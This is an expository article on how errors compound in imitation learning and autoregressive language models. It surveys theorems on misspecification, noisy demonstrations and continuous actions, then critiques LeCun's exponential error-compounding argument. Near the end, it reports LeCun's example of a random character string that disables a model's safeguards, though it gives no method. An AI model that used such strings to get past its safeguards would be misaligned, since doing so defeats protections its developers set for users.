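To compare two models on a recorded run, the ρ-estimator takes the ratio x between the probabilities they give to the entire run and computes

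(1 − √x)/(1 + √x).

This score lies between −1 and 1, whereas the difference in log loss, −log x, is unbounded. When A is compared with B, a red form counts about 1 point against A instead of 69.3. Each ordinary form counts about 0.015 points in A's favor, because A gives the correct answer a slightly higher probability. Over 1,000 forms, A has about 1 point against it and about 15 in its favor, so the ρ-estimator selects A.

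With more than two models, the method compares each model with every other and selects the one whose worst result is best. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this keeps the approximation factor below a constant at every horizon, so the recordings contain enough information to avoid error growth. The constant in their proof is 68, so the guarantee is mainly useful for long sequences.

The method is easy to apply to ten trained models because it needs at most a hundred comparisons. Using it to train a neural network would be impractical, because it would mean searching for both the best weights and the rival weights against which they score worst. The score also depends on the probability of the whole run, so it can't be split into a sum over tokens as log loss can.

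For distillation, Rohatgi and colleagues propose a simpler change that uses the teacher's own token probabilities. Before taking the logarithm, they mix a small share λ of the teacher's probability into the student's. They set λ to 1/(T²n), which is one in 100 million for T = 100 and n = 10,000. With these values, a token that the student gives zero probability adds at most 18.4 more to the student's loss than to the teacher's, instead of an infinite amount. Combined with splitting the data, this change gives an approximation factor of about T, apart from logarithmic terms, with no condition on W.

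### Why per-token losses can't do better

A factor of about T remains after these changes. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when the model has a separate component for each position, no loss that sums per-token terms can do better in general, even with unlimited data.

The proof uses a guessing game in which the expert always writes the same string of T binary digits, and each prompt is a random string of T binary digits. For each position in the output, the learner picks a component labeled with a string of T digits. The component writes its label's digit at that position, unless the prompt is identical to the label or the output so far doesn't match it, in which case the component writes an error symbol. The learner does best by picking the component labeled with the expert's string at every position. The output is then wrong only when the prompt is identical to that string.

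A per-token loss at position 1 depends only on the expert's first digit, so the learner has to guess the rest of the label. At each later position, there is a 50% chance that the next digit rules out the current guess and the learner has to choose a new label. With T = 100, it ends up using about 50 different labels. Each one causes an error on one prompt, so the learner's error is about 50 times that of the best choice.

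But no one would ever see an error on 50 prompts out of 2¹⁰⁰. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and it is unknown whether the barrier also holds when the best available policy has a noticeable error. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position instead of separate components. The example with the forms avoids both objections, since A's error is noticeable and the two models need not have separate components, but it applies only to log loss.

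This limit also applies to forward training, even though that method queries the expert about situations the learner reaches. It is an open question whether other interactive methods can avoid it.

### What fast algorithms can achieve

A fast algorithm might still do better if it did not work token by token. Rohatgi and colleagues study this possibility for *autoregressive linear models*. For each possible next token, these models use a fixed function to compute d numbers from that token and the text so far. They multiply the numbers by learned weights, add up the results, and turn the totals into probabilities. They resemble the last layer of a language model whose other layers no longer change. Log-loss training is fast for these models and, with the data split as above, has an approximation factor on the order of T.

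Doing much better is probably infeasible. The proof relies on a cryptography problem called *learning parity with noise*. Someone secretly chooses positions in a string of bits, then gives out many random strings, each with one extra bit. The extra bit indicates whether the string has an odd number of ones at the secret positions, but it is sometimes wrong. Cryptographers believe no fast algorithm can find the positions when the strings are long.

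Rohatgi and colleagues encode this problem in sequences of tokens, spreading the information in the extra bit over all T steps so that each step carries only a little of it. An algorithm with a small approximation factor could recover that information. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in T and d can guarantee an approximation factor that is constant or grows like log T.

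The theorem does not rule out a factor such as √T, which would be 10 instead of 100 when T = 100. It also does not apply if the learner receives the expert's token probabilities, as a student model can in distillation. Like the other lower bounds, it concerns only the worst case.

For models with two possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that uses more computing to gain accuracy. It divides the sequence into chunks of K tokens and learns each chunk as a whole, using a version of the ρ-estimator that is easier to compute. This reduces the factor to the order of T/K. For a fixed K, the running time is polynomial in T, but their bounds on data and time grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant multiple of K². Practical amounts of computing could therefore divide the factor by only a small constant.

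### A different measure of distance

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the growth with T is an artifact of using the Hellinger distance. They instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over whole sequences, which is the model's expected log loss minus the expert's, so log-loss training minimizes it directly. The KL divergence of a sequence also equals the sum of its per-token divergences, whereas squared Hellinger distances don't add up this way.

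With this measure, they prove that the approximation factor of log-loss training does not grow with the horizon T, as long as W is finite. The statistical error grows with T instead, on the order of T log|Π|/n. They consider this preferable because more data can reduce the statistical error.

By this measure, log-loss training correctly selects B in the example with the forms, because B has a KL divergence of 0.0618 and A has one of 0.0693. But A's divergence is proportional to T. It rises from 0.0069 for 10 boxes to 0.69 for 1,000, although A gets one form in 1,000 wrong in either case. The approximation factor stays constant because A scores worse on KL divergence as T grows.

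Xu and colleagues use their result to bound lost reward by √(KL/2) when a run's total reward lies between 0 and 1. For 100 boxes, the bound is 0.19 for A and 0.18 for B, while the true failure rates are 0.001 and 0.06. Someone who needs correctly completed forms would want A, so for that purpose the growth with T is a real drawback of log-loss training.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the factor of T in the statistical error is unavoidable when each step has its own rule. They argue that the same holds when the learner shares one rule across steps, because the expert may still use a different rule at each step. But the total error then also includes the distance from the expert to the best shared rule, which more data cannot reduce. The argument therefore doesn't establish that the statistical error must grow with T when the rule is shared.

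### How misspecified are large language models?

These theorems don't determine how far large language models are from being able to represent their training text. A model's log loss on human text combines its own errors with the text's unpredictability, which no one knows exactly. Distillation is easier to study because the teacher's probabilities are available.

For long texts, even the best available model may be so far from the source that the approximation factor becomes meaningless. If its squared Hellinger distance from the source is 0.01 at every token, whatever came before, the squared distance between whole sequences is 0.79 over 100 tokens and 1.99 over 1,000, where the maximum is 2. An approximation factor of 3 would then allow any model, because three times either distance exceeds the maximum. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether their notion of misspecification suits pretraining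 and leave finding a better one to future work.

If larger models came much closer to the source, errors should build up more slowly in the text they generate. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested this in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* using a model's *entropy*, its average log loss on its own output. If a model copied the source perfectly, its entropy would equal its log loss on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had earlier described how entropy per token rises as a model generates more text.

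Cao and colleagues studied four families of models from 2024 or earlier, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. In all three tasks, entropy was well above log loss, and the gap widened as the output grew longer. Making a model ten times as large roughly halved the average gap for code but reduced it by only about a tenth for articles and stories.

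This slow improvement could be due to limited data rather than misspecification, in which case a model with ample capacity would have the same problem. Cao and colleagues explain it this way, using a simplified model that goes permanently off track once it generates a token that appeared only once in its training data. In most text, a few tokens are very common and a great many are rare, so more training data always brings in new rare ones. If the frequency of a token is proportional to 1/rank^α, the chance of generating one seen only once falls like m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. They measured α as about 1.5 for code, which means that a tenfold reduction takes 1,000 times as much data. For prose, α is close to 1, so the chance hardly falls as the data grows.

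Lowering the *temperature*, which makes likely tokens even likelier, reduces entropy, and so does training a model to follow instructions. This helps explain how chat models can write long, coherent answers despite the drift in the underlying models. But Cao and colleagues found that both methods increase log loss on human text, because the output becomes less varied. They prove that a model could avoid this tradeoff if it could accurately predict how much entropy each possible next token would lead to later. Their procedure is impractical, however, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

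## Exponential error growth with noisy demonstrations or continuous actions

When a model can't represent the expert, log-loss training can multiply its error by about T, the length of the task. Noisy recordings and continuous actions can be far more harmful on long tasks. If the recordings of the expert contain random errors, the number of recordings a learner needs can grow exponentially with T, because few of them still show what the expert would do late in a run. If the actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles, the learner's error can grow exponentially with T even when the recordings are perfect, because its own reactions can amplify a tiny deviation.

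### Learning from an expert who slips

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a setting where a random action replaces the expert's choice with probability η at each step, and the run continues from wherever that action leads. The learner sees only these noisy runs but has to do as well as the expert would without the noise.

A perfect copy of the noisy expert would not be good enough. If the expert slips with probability η = 0.01 at each step and a single slip ruins a run, it succeeds in 37 percent of 100-step runs but only 1 in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps.

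Suppose the learner knows how often slips happen and which actions they produce. It can then look for the policy that best fits the recordings after adding the noise. If the clean expert is deterministic and belongs to the set of available policies, this method works, but it can need about

(1 − η)^−(T+2)

times as many recordings as it would without noise.

| Chance of a slip per step (η) | Factor for T = 100 | Factor for T = 1,000 |
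|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 24,000 |
| 0.1 | 46,000 | 7 × 10⁴⁵ |

The factor is roughly e^(ηT), where ηT is the average number of slips in a recording. Noise therefore does little harm until a typical recording contains several slips.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that no other way of using the recordings avoids the exponential growth. Their example amounts to a row of T rooms, each with buttons A, B and C. Button A leads to the next room, and the other two drop the player into a cellar with no way out. The expert presses A in every room before the last. In the last room it always presses the same button, either A or B, and the learner has to find out which. A slip in an earlier room is always a press of C, and a slip in the last room is a press of A or B at random.

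A recording is informative only if the expert reached the last room without slipping. For η = 0.01 and T = 1,000, that happens in about 1 recording in 23,000. Even with 10,000 recordings, there is a 65 percent chance that none is informative and the learner has to guess, whereas without noise a single recording would be enough.

The learner in this example knows where every button leads, so the result also applies to text. How much it matters for text depends on how a slip affects the rest of the recording. If slips had no effect on later steps, a recording of any length would show the expert's real choice at about 99 percent of steps. A typo rarely makes the rest of a document useless as training data, but a wrong number early in a long calculation can make every later line wrong.

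### Asking a noisy expert

The exponential growth disappears if the learner can act for itself and ask the noisy expert what to do in each situation it reaches. The learner records the answers without acting on them, so a wrong answer doesn't affect the rest of the run. In the row of rooms, the learner can press A until it reaches the last room and then ask. The answer is right 99.5 percent of the time, so a few runs are enough to learn the right action. With a noise-free expert, however, asking gives no advantage in the worst case.

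Sriraman and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning). It gives every available policy a weight and runs the weighted mixture. After each run, it raises the weights of the policies that best predicted the expert's answers, allowing for noise. The number of runs it needs grows with T² instead of exponentially. This guarantee also covers experts who choose at random, which makes learning from recordings harder than in the table above. The next table compares the two guarantees for such experts at η = 0.01, omitting constants and other shared factors.

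| Horizon | Recordings alone | Runs with questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 175 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 1.0 million |
| 2,000 | 54 billion | 4.1 million |

At this noise level, questions have the better guarantee only once T reaches a value somewhat below 1,000 steps. The figures for questions may be too pessimistic, since the best lower bound that Sriraman and colleagues prove for them grows with T rather than T².

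Both columns assume that the learner knows the noise. For a deterministic expert, it can do without this knowledge, and the number of runs it needs no longer depends on T. Let α be the highest possible chance of a slip, and let ρ be the highest probability with which a slip produces any particular action. The condition is

α(1 + ρ) < 1.

The expert takes its intended action with probability at least 1 − α, and slips produce any given wrong action with probability at most αρ. The condition therefore makes the intended action the most common one in every situation. The expert can slip up to seven times in eight if slips pick one of seven digits at random, but it must slip less than half the time if slips always produce the same wrong action. All these guarantees also require the learner's policy class to contain the clean expert's policy.

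### Tests on sums and word problems

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on small transformers that added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing the running total after each number. The teacher replaced each total with a random digit with probability 0.2. One replacement in seven was correct by chance, but after the first wrong total, everything the teacher wrote was random.

Only about 8,800 of the 3 million teacher recordings used for training (about 0.29 percent) were correct throughout. The clean teacher had needed about 160,000 examples to reach perfect accuracy.

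The experiment compared behavior cloning with *on-policy distillation*, in which a teacher model scores or corrects a student's own outputs. The standard form samples each of the student's tokens from the student's probabilities. The form suggested by the theory always takes the student's most probable token, which makes the student less likely to reach a wrong total. Each form had two versions, one where the student learns from tokens the teacher supplies and one where the teacher scores the student's tokens.

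Behavior cloning learned fastest from a clean teacher. With the noisy teacher, both most-likely-token versions reached perfect accuracy, while behavior cloning and both standard versions had learned nothing after more than a million runs. The test also built in the worst feature of the row of rooms, because the teacher's answers became random once the student had written a wrong total. It confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often real data behave this way.

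When the researchers varied the length of the sums from 3 to 31 numbers and the noise from 0 to 0.2, the versions that used the most likely token remained stable in almost every setting. Behavior cloning got worse when the sums were long and the noise was high, but a little noise sometimes helped it. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the noise exposed it to situations off the expert's usual path, much as Pomerleau's shifted images did for ALVINN.

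The other test used GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million. Before training, the student solved 9.09 percent of the problems. The teacher solved 59.89 percent at temperature 1 but none at temperature 4, where its output often degenerated into random characters.

With the temperature-1 teacher, every version of on-policy distillation clearly beat behavior cloning, and the best reached about 40 percent. With the temperature-4 teacher, behavior cloning and the standard versions scored zero, while both versions based on the most likely token improved on the student's original 9.09 percent.

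This is remarkable for a teacher that never gets an answer right, but a high temperature is a special kind of noise that flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing which token is most likely. In the versions where the teacher scores tokens, the student also receives these probabilities directly, which carry more information than a noisy expert's answers would. The student is much smaller than the teacher, so misspecification probably explains some of the advantage over behavior cloning at temperature 1.

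### Small errors in a stable system

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that, with continuous actions, a learner's error in use can be exp(Ω(T)) times its error on the expert's runs, even when the recordings are free of noise and the expert is deterministic. Here T is the number of steps, and the factor grows at least as fast as some fixed number above 1 raised to the power T. In the main theorem that number is 1.05, which gives a factor of about 130 over 100 steps. The growth stops at a cap that depends on how sharply the learner's actions can change from one situation to the next.

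The systems in the theorem are stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast, both when the expert is in control and when nobody acts. The expert's actions vary smoothly with the situation. The theorem applies to imitators that have no memory, whose average action also varies smoothly, and whose randomness, if any, has the same distribution in every situation. They can be trained by any method that learns only from recordings.

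The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but require opposite reactions. In one version, the state is two numbers, x and y, and each step adds the actions u and v to them.

| | Next x | Next y | Expert's u | Expert's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.3x |
| System 2 | −0.95x + 0.3y + u | 0.6y + v | 0.95x − 0.3y | 0 |

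Suppose the expert's runs start with x = 0. In both systems the expert then plays u = −0.3y and v = 0, so x stays at zero and y shrinks by 40 percent per step. The recordings don't show which system the learner is in or how the expert would react if x were not zero.

The learner copies u = −0.3y and must add its own reaction to x, say ax. A smooth policy's reaction is nearly proportional to x when x is small, so this covers every simple imitator. Each step then multiplies x by 1.2 + a in system 1 and by −0.95 + a in system 2. x shrinks only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2 in system 1 and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system 2, and no value satisfies both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes the size of x grow by 7.5 percent per step in either system, so a deviation of 0.001 becomes about 1.4 after 100 steps.

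A learner that did nothing would be safe, because both systems settle down by themselves, but it would not match the recordings. Also, in system 1, the influence of y normally pulls x back toward zero, and copying u = −0.3y cancels that influence.

In the full construction, half the runs start in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only estimate. The error in that estimate causes the first deviation, a small nonzero x at the next step.

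In simulations of this construction, a cloned policy's error when deployed rose during training, while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system kept damping their effects.

If the system is unstable without any control actions, the paper proves a growth factor of 2ᵀ for any learner that has only recorded demonstrations, even one with memory and no limits on how it chooses actions. An error of 0.001 then reaches the maximum within about ten steps. This example needs a more complicated state, with at least 43 numbers for a horizon of 100.

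### Why the result does not carry over to tokens

Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound does not rule out exponential error growth for steering angles and other continuous actions. It counts any difference from the expert's action as an error, and a learner's continuous actions almost never match the expert's exactly, so the bound gives no useful limit. For example, a learner with n exact examples of a smooth curve can estimate the rest of the curve to within about 1/n, but its chance of predicting the exact value at a new point is zero.

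With a finite vocabulary, a learner can choose the same token as the expert, or give every token nearly the same probability as the expert does. The T²ε bound is then informative regardless of what happens after a mistake.

The two-systems argument also depends on the learner not knowing how its actions affect the state. If it knew it was in system 1, it would choose a reaction that works there. This condition doesn't hold for a language model, because the effect of an action is always known.

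### Ways out for continuous actions

*Action chunking* means choosing several actions at once and carrying them out without looking at the state in between. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth in systems that are stable when nobody acts. The learner's reactions make x grow in the two systems, and chunking makes those reactions less frequent.

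The example also shows why chunk length matters. If the learner doesn't react to a deviation in x, the deviation first grows by about 60 percent in system 1 and takes 19 steps to fall below its original size. After 40 steps, about a fifth of the original deviation is left, compared with an eighth in system 2. The drawback of a long chunk is that the learner can't respond to anything unexpected until the chunk ends.

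Many robots are stable in the required sense because the policy only sends target positions, which a fast low-level controller then tracks. Engineers usually justify chunking on other grounds, such as that it helps with long-term planning, so Zhang and colleagues' result gives them a separate reason to use it.

The theorem's lower bound also need not hold for policies with richer randomness. In a simpler example from *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning*, the state is a single number that is multiplied by either 1.05 or −1.05 at each step, and the learner doesn't know which. It can guess the sign at random each time and add the action that would cancel the state if the guess were right. Half the time this sends the state exactly to zero, where it stays. Otherwise the deviation is multiplied by 2.1. After ten steps, the chance that the state is still nonzero is less than one in a thousand.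 If the cost of a step is at most 1, then with a starting deviation of 0.001, the expected cost at any step is at most about 0.0016.

A policy with a memory could do even better here, because one step reveals the sign. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can also randomize differently in different states. In the simulations they did better than ordinary behavior cloning, and adding action chunking helped further. However, the paper still proves a weaker lower bound for a broad class of random policies, and none of these methods helps in the worst case for unstable systems.

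For unstable systems, the recordings themselves have to change. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations is enough. In the two systems, the noise would push x away from zero, and the recordings would show whether the expert reacts with −1.2x or 0.95x. Unlike in DAgger, the expert doesn't have to answer questions about the learner's runs.

Noise helps here because the expert can recover from the disturbances, unlike a slip in the row of rooms, which is permanent. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, noisy demonstrations worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, they were more reliable than DAgger, where poor runs by the learner hurt performance.

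### Robot actions as tokens

Many recent robot models avoid continuous outputs by dividing each action into bins and predicting the bin as a token. A learner can then match the expert's policy exactly, but rounding introduces its own error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* shows when this error stays limited.

For an expert who chooses at random, the extra cost is at most on the order of

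T√(log|Π|/n) + T²q,

where q is the average rounding error. Like the paper's bound for near misses, this one requires a stable system and action probabilities that change smoothly with the state. Rounding errors then compound quadratically at worst. More recordings reduce the first term but not the second, which is about 10 for T = 100 and q = 0.001, ignoring constants.

The rounding method also matters. Equal bins guarantee a small error for every possible action. Some robot models instead learn a set of representative actions from the data, which can give a small average error on the expert's runs but a large error on actions the expert rarely takes. The paper constructs a stable system with a smooth, deterministic expert in which such a learned set leads to a large loss at every step, however small q is. Unlimited data would not help, because the loss comes from carrying out the rounded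 actions.

As a remedy, the paper proposes also learning a model of the system. The learner uses this model to simulate the whole run from the starting state, then carries out the simulated actions without observing the real states. This is action chunking with one chunk that spans the run, and it reduces the rounding term to about Tq, or 0.1 in the example. The model must stay accurate for T steps, so the paper suggests simulating shorter stretches in practice.

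A lower bound shows that the rounding term can't shrink much further. If the learner builds its policy for each step only from data up to that step, its worst-case loss is at least on the order of T(1/n + q) for a deterministic expert and T(1/√n + q) for a random one. A loss proportional to Tq remains however many recordings the learner has.

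## The argument from compounding error against language models

The best-known argument that language models must fail on long answers uses none of these theorems. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) and for many years also at Meta, has made it in talks and posts since 2023:

1. Each token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers with probability e.
2. These departures are independent of one another.
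3. The model never repairs a departure.
4. An answer of T tokens is therefore correct with probability (1 − e)ᵀ.

LeCun writes n for the length, so the formula usually appears as (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, the chance of a correct answer is 90 percent at 100 tokens, 37 percent at 1,000 and 0.005 percent at 10,000.

*SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), a slide deck for an NYU seminar on September 10, 2025, shows the formula next to a tree of all possible token sequences, with a smaller subtree of correct answers. The slides include the condition "assuming independence of errors", which is missing from the same slide in the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). Neither version mentions repairing errors. The third premise comes from the drawing, in which a token that leaves the subtree leads only to wrong answers.

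Both versions conclude that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In his original posts, preserved on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun argues that training can reduce e but not to zero, so the solution would be a fluent model that is not *autoregressive*, meaning that it does not generate each token from the ones before it.

### How the formula differs from the theorems

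The formula holds for any T independent decisions. A clerk who copies 1,000 numbers, with a 0.001 probability of getting each one wrong, has a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes, even though no mistake affects the next number. A model that chose all 1,000 tokens at once, without seeing its own output, would have the same chance if its e were also 0.001. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect a model that isn't autoregressive to do better.

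Kääriäinen's and Ross and Bagnell's results concern the extra harm that a learner's mistakes cause by changing its later inputs. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, a tagger whose mistakes don't affect later labels gets one label wrong on average, while the tagger in Kääriäinen's chain gets 284 wrong. Both produce a perfect sequence 37 percent of the time, so the formula gives the same result for both.

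The two arguments share only the first step of Ross and Bagnell's proof, which bounds the chance of any mistake by Tε. The proof then bounds how much loss a mistake can cause. LeCun's argument has no such step, because it counts an answer with one departure as a complete failure.

### Who cites which result

LeCun's slides cite only one source for the formula, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues on the limits of transformers in tasks that combine many steps. The slides don't cite the imitation-learning theorems.

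Other writers have connected the two literatures. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) cite Kääriäinen, Ross and Bagnell, LeCun, and Dziri together for the worry that small errors may ruin long sequences. They then calculate that an error rate of 0.01 per token gives about an 86 percent chance of at least one error in 200 tokens. A reader of that passage alone could mistake the older theorems for proofs of the formula. Bachmann and Nagarajan later say, correctly, that the older work formalized the worry "in a different form".

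Some later citations of Bachmann and Nagarajan are less accurate. Rohatgi and colleagues cite them along with LeCun for the speculation that error amplification is a fundamental limitation. That is LeCun's view, but Bachmann and Nagarajan consider error amplification a superficial failure and argue that a different failure, which occurs during training, is more serious. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) credits them with identifying exposure bias as one of three pitfalls of teacher forcing, although Bachmann and Nagarajan separate errors in generation from failures in training.

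People on forums often treat the two arguments as one. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a LessWrong post, quotes a defense of LeCun by the commenter Razied. In Razied's example, a model writing chess commentary states that the queen was captured when it wasn't. The model then continues as if the statement were true, and its text drifts further from anything in a chess book. Razied compares this to behavior cloning and correctly cites DAgger as a method for addressing such drift, but also uses the formula (1 − e)ⁿ, which involves no drift.

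vessenes, in *Ask HN*, a 2025 discussion on the site Hacker News, summarizes LeCun's view as a claim that choosing tokens one at a time leads to runaway errors that "can't be damped mathematically". None of the theorems imply this. Even in Kääriäinen's chain, an occasional clear photograph of the lamp is enough to stop errors from growing.

### If many answers are correct

In Bachmann and Nagarajan's version of the formula, each prompt has one correct response, and every other token is an error. That suits a multiplication problem, but most text allows many good continuations. Suppose a 100-token answer has ten places where either of two words would do. A perfect writer who chose between them at random would match a given reference answer only once in 1,024 attempts, on average.

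LeCun's version avoids this problem because the subtree can contain any number of correct answers. But then e isn't the rate at which the model's tokens differ from a reference text, and it can't be measured by next-token accuracy. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the example of programs that differ in variable names, layout or even algorithm but all meet the same specification. For such a task, one would have to estimate e from how often whole programs fail their tests.

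A defender of LeCun can rightly reply that the algebra works for any e above zero, but the length at which answers become unreliable depends entirely on e. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out that the chance of success halves about every (log 2)/e tokens. This is about 70 tokens for e = 0.01, 700 for e = 0.001 and 700,000 for e = 0.000001. Without a measured e, one can't use the argument to predict failure at any particular length.

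### If errors are not independent or equally likely

The formula doesn't actually need independence. Let eₜ be the probability that the answer leaves the correct set at token t, given that it has not left before. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that it never leaves is

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_T),

however the errors are related. If every eₜ equals e, this is (1 − e)ᵀ. The important question is whether eₜ stays constant as a correct answer gets longer.

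*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses the formula with an error rate of 0.05 per move to predict success on puzzles. For the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves, the predicted success rate is 0.15 percent. The paper treats such figures as upper limits, because an error that makes the next step harder can only reduce success. But if the error rate applies to moves made when all earlier moves were correct, what happens after the first error doesn't matter, because the attempt has already failed.

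If the rate is instead an average over all the model's tokens, clustered errors make perfect answers more common. Suppose one token in 1,000 is wrong on average. With independent errors, about 37 percent of 1,000-token answers are perfect. If the wrong tokens come in bursts of ten, an answer of that length contains 0.1 bursts on average, and about 90 percent of answers are perfect. If the errors were spread so evenly that every answer contained exactly one, none would be perfect.

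The rate eₜ can also rise with length. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on repetitive tasks with one correct output, earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones, and accuracy could fall faster than the formula predicts.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that in ordinary text the decline is slower. They divide tokens into a few *key tokens*, which depend on distant context or on facts, and a majority that the nearby text largely determines. If k of the T tokens are key tokens, the chance of a correct answer is about

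(1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ᵀ⁻ᵏ.

They cite a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on long-range context.

Uneven error rates alone barely change the chance of success. Suppose an answer has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 0.01 and 910 others with a rate of 0.0001. The average rate is about 0.001 and the chance of success is 37 percent, the same as if every token had the average rate. The chance would be higher if key tokens became rarer as the answer got longer. The table assumes 90 key tokens in the first 1,000, an error rate of 0.01 for each, and no errors elsewhere.

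| Growth in the number of key tokens | Key tokens at T = 10,000 | Correct at T = 1,000 | Correct at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to T | 900 | 40% | 0.01% |
| In proportion to √T | 285 | 40% | 6% |
| In proportion to log T | 120 | 40% | 30% |
| None after the first 1,000 tokens | 90 | 40% | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues favor the slower kinds of growth, reasoning that even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. But they also describe the share of key tokens as small and stable, and a stable share corresponds to the first row, where the decline is exponential. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Slower growth is plausible for a long proof that follows one plan, but less so for a list of 500 separate facts.

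### If the model corrects itself

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) repeats the third premise, stating that a model cannot roll back an early error. A plain language model can't delete a token, but it can write "that was wrong" and continue from a corrected version.

The writer Gwern makes this objection in the LessWrong discussion. A model that writes out its reasoning may reach a wrong result and then correct it before answering. The chance of error has then risen and fallen, which the formula doesn't allow. If every additional token only added risk, writing out the steps would make answers worse.

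Whether such an episode contradicts the third premise depends on what "correct" means. If only the final answer counts and there is no length limit, almost any beginning has a correct continuation, because the model can discard what it has written and start again. Few tokens then leave LeCun's subtree, and e is much smaller than the rate of visible mistakes. If e is the rate of visible mistakes, the model can return to the subtree and the third premise is false. In both cases, one can't use the formula to calculate the chance of a correct final answer from the rate of visible mistakes.

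Miranda suggests testing the formula against a simple alternative with two states, on track and off track, much like the lamp with occasional clear photographs. Suppose the model goes off track with probability e at each token, and returns with probability r at each token after that. In a long answer, the chance that it is on track at the end approaches

r/(e + r).

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, this is 91 percent, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. With r = 0.001, it is 50 percent. The formula is the special case r = 0.

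Razied replied that models have to learn how to recover from mistakes, and that published text contains few examples of recovery. Authors seldom write that the queen was captured and then take it back. Razied thought that a dataset of model mistakes with their corrections would have to be many times larger than the internet. The LessWrong post's answer is that a model may only need to learn to correct small deviations before they grow. Developers can also train a model on its own outputs instead of relying on published text.

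Some mistakes can't be corrected by writing more text. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, the error is permanent, so the third premise is reasonable for such actions.

### If something else checks the work

A program can run tests, and a proof checker such as Lean can reject an invalid step. Suppose that e = 0.001 and a perfect checker examines the output every 100 tokens. If the checker finds an error, the model rewrites that block, up to a total of five attempts. A block is wrong about 9.5 percent of the time, and all five attempts fail about 8 times in a million. The chance of a correct result is then 99.99 percent at 1,000 tokens and 99.9 percent at 10,000, and the model writes only about a tenth more text.

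The checks have to happen during generation. If the checker can only examine a finished output of 10,000 tokens, the model needs about 22,000 attempts on average to produce a correct one.

Checks also have to be accurate. If the checker misses one wrong block in ten, and the model retries as often as necessary, the success rate falls to 90 percent at 1,000 tokens and 35 percent at 10,000. The decline is again exponential, at about a tenth of the original rate. There may be no checker this reliable for essays or advice.

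Majority voting is a weaker kind of check that needs no outside tool. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer wins. This can improve accuracy even if errors compound uniformly. If each attempt is right 37 percent of the time and the wrong answers are all different, the right answer still wins the vote. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from voting on grade-school math problems, and incorrectly argue that uniformly compounding errors would rule it out. The gain shows that voting can overcome the formula's low success rates, but it isn't evidence that the formula is wrong about a single attempt.

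LeCun could count a model with a checker as the "major redesign" he calls for in the slides. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he describes a system that scores possible answers and searches for the best one, which is close to generating text and checking it. But he wants the system to search over abstract representations of an answer before it puts anything into words.

### LeCun's stronger argument

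In the same interview, from March 2024, LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". When Fridman asked whether mostly true training data might pull a model back toward the truth, LeCun gave an answer that does not depend on the formula.

Developers can train a model to answer the most common questions, which LeCun estimated make up perhaps 80 percent of what people ask. But those questions are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and the model may produce nonsense on the rest. LeCun's examples were a string of random characters that disables a model's safeguards, and an English question with a few words replaced by their equivalents in another language. He argued that there are too many unusual prompts for any amount of fine-tuning to cover.

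This is a better argument because it explains where errors should be common. It also gives a reason to doubt that the formula describes average performance. Suppose e is 0.00001 on 80 percent of prompts and 0.01 on the rest. The average e is about 0.002, so the formula gives a success rate of 13 percent at 1,000 tokens and about 2 in a billion at 10,000. The actual rates would be 79 percent and 72 percent, because most answers to the common prompts would still be correct even though almost all long answers to the unusual ones would fail.

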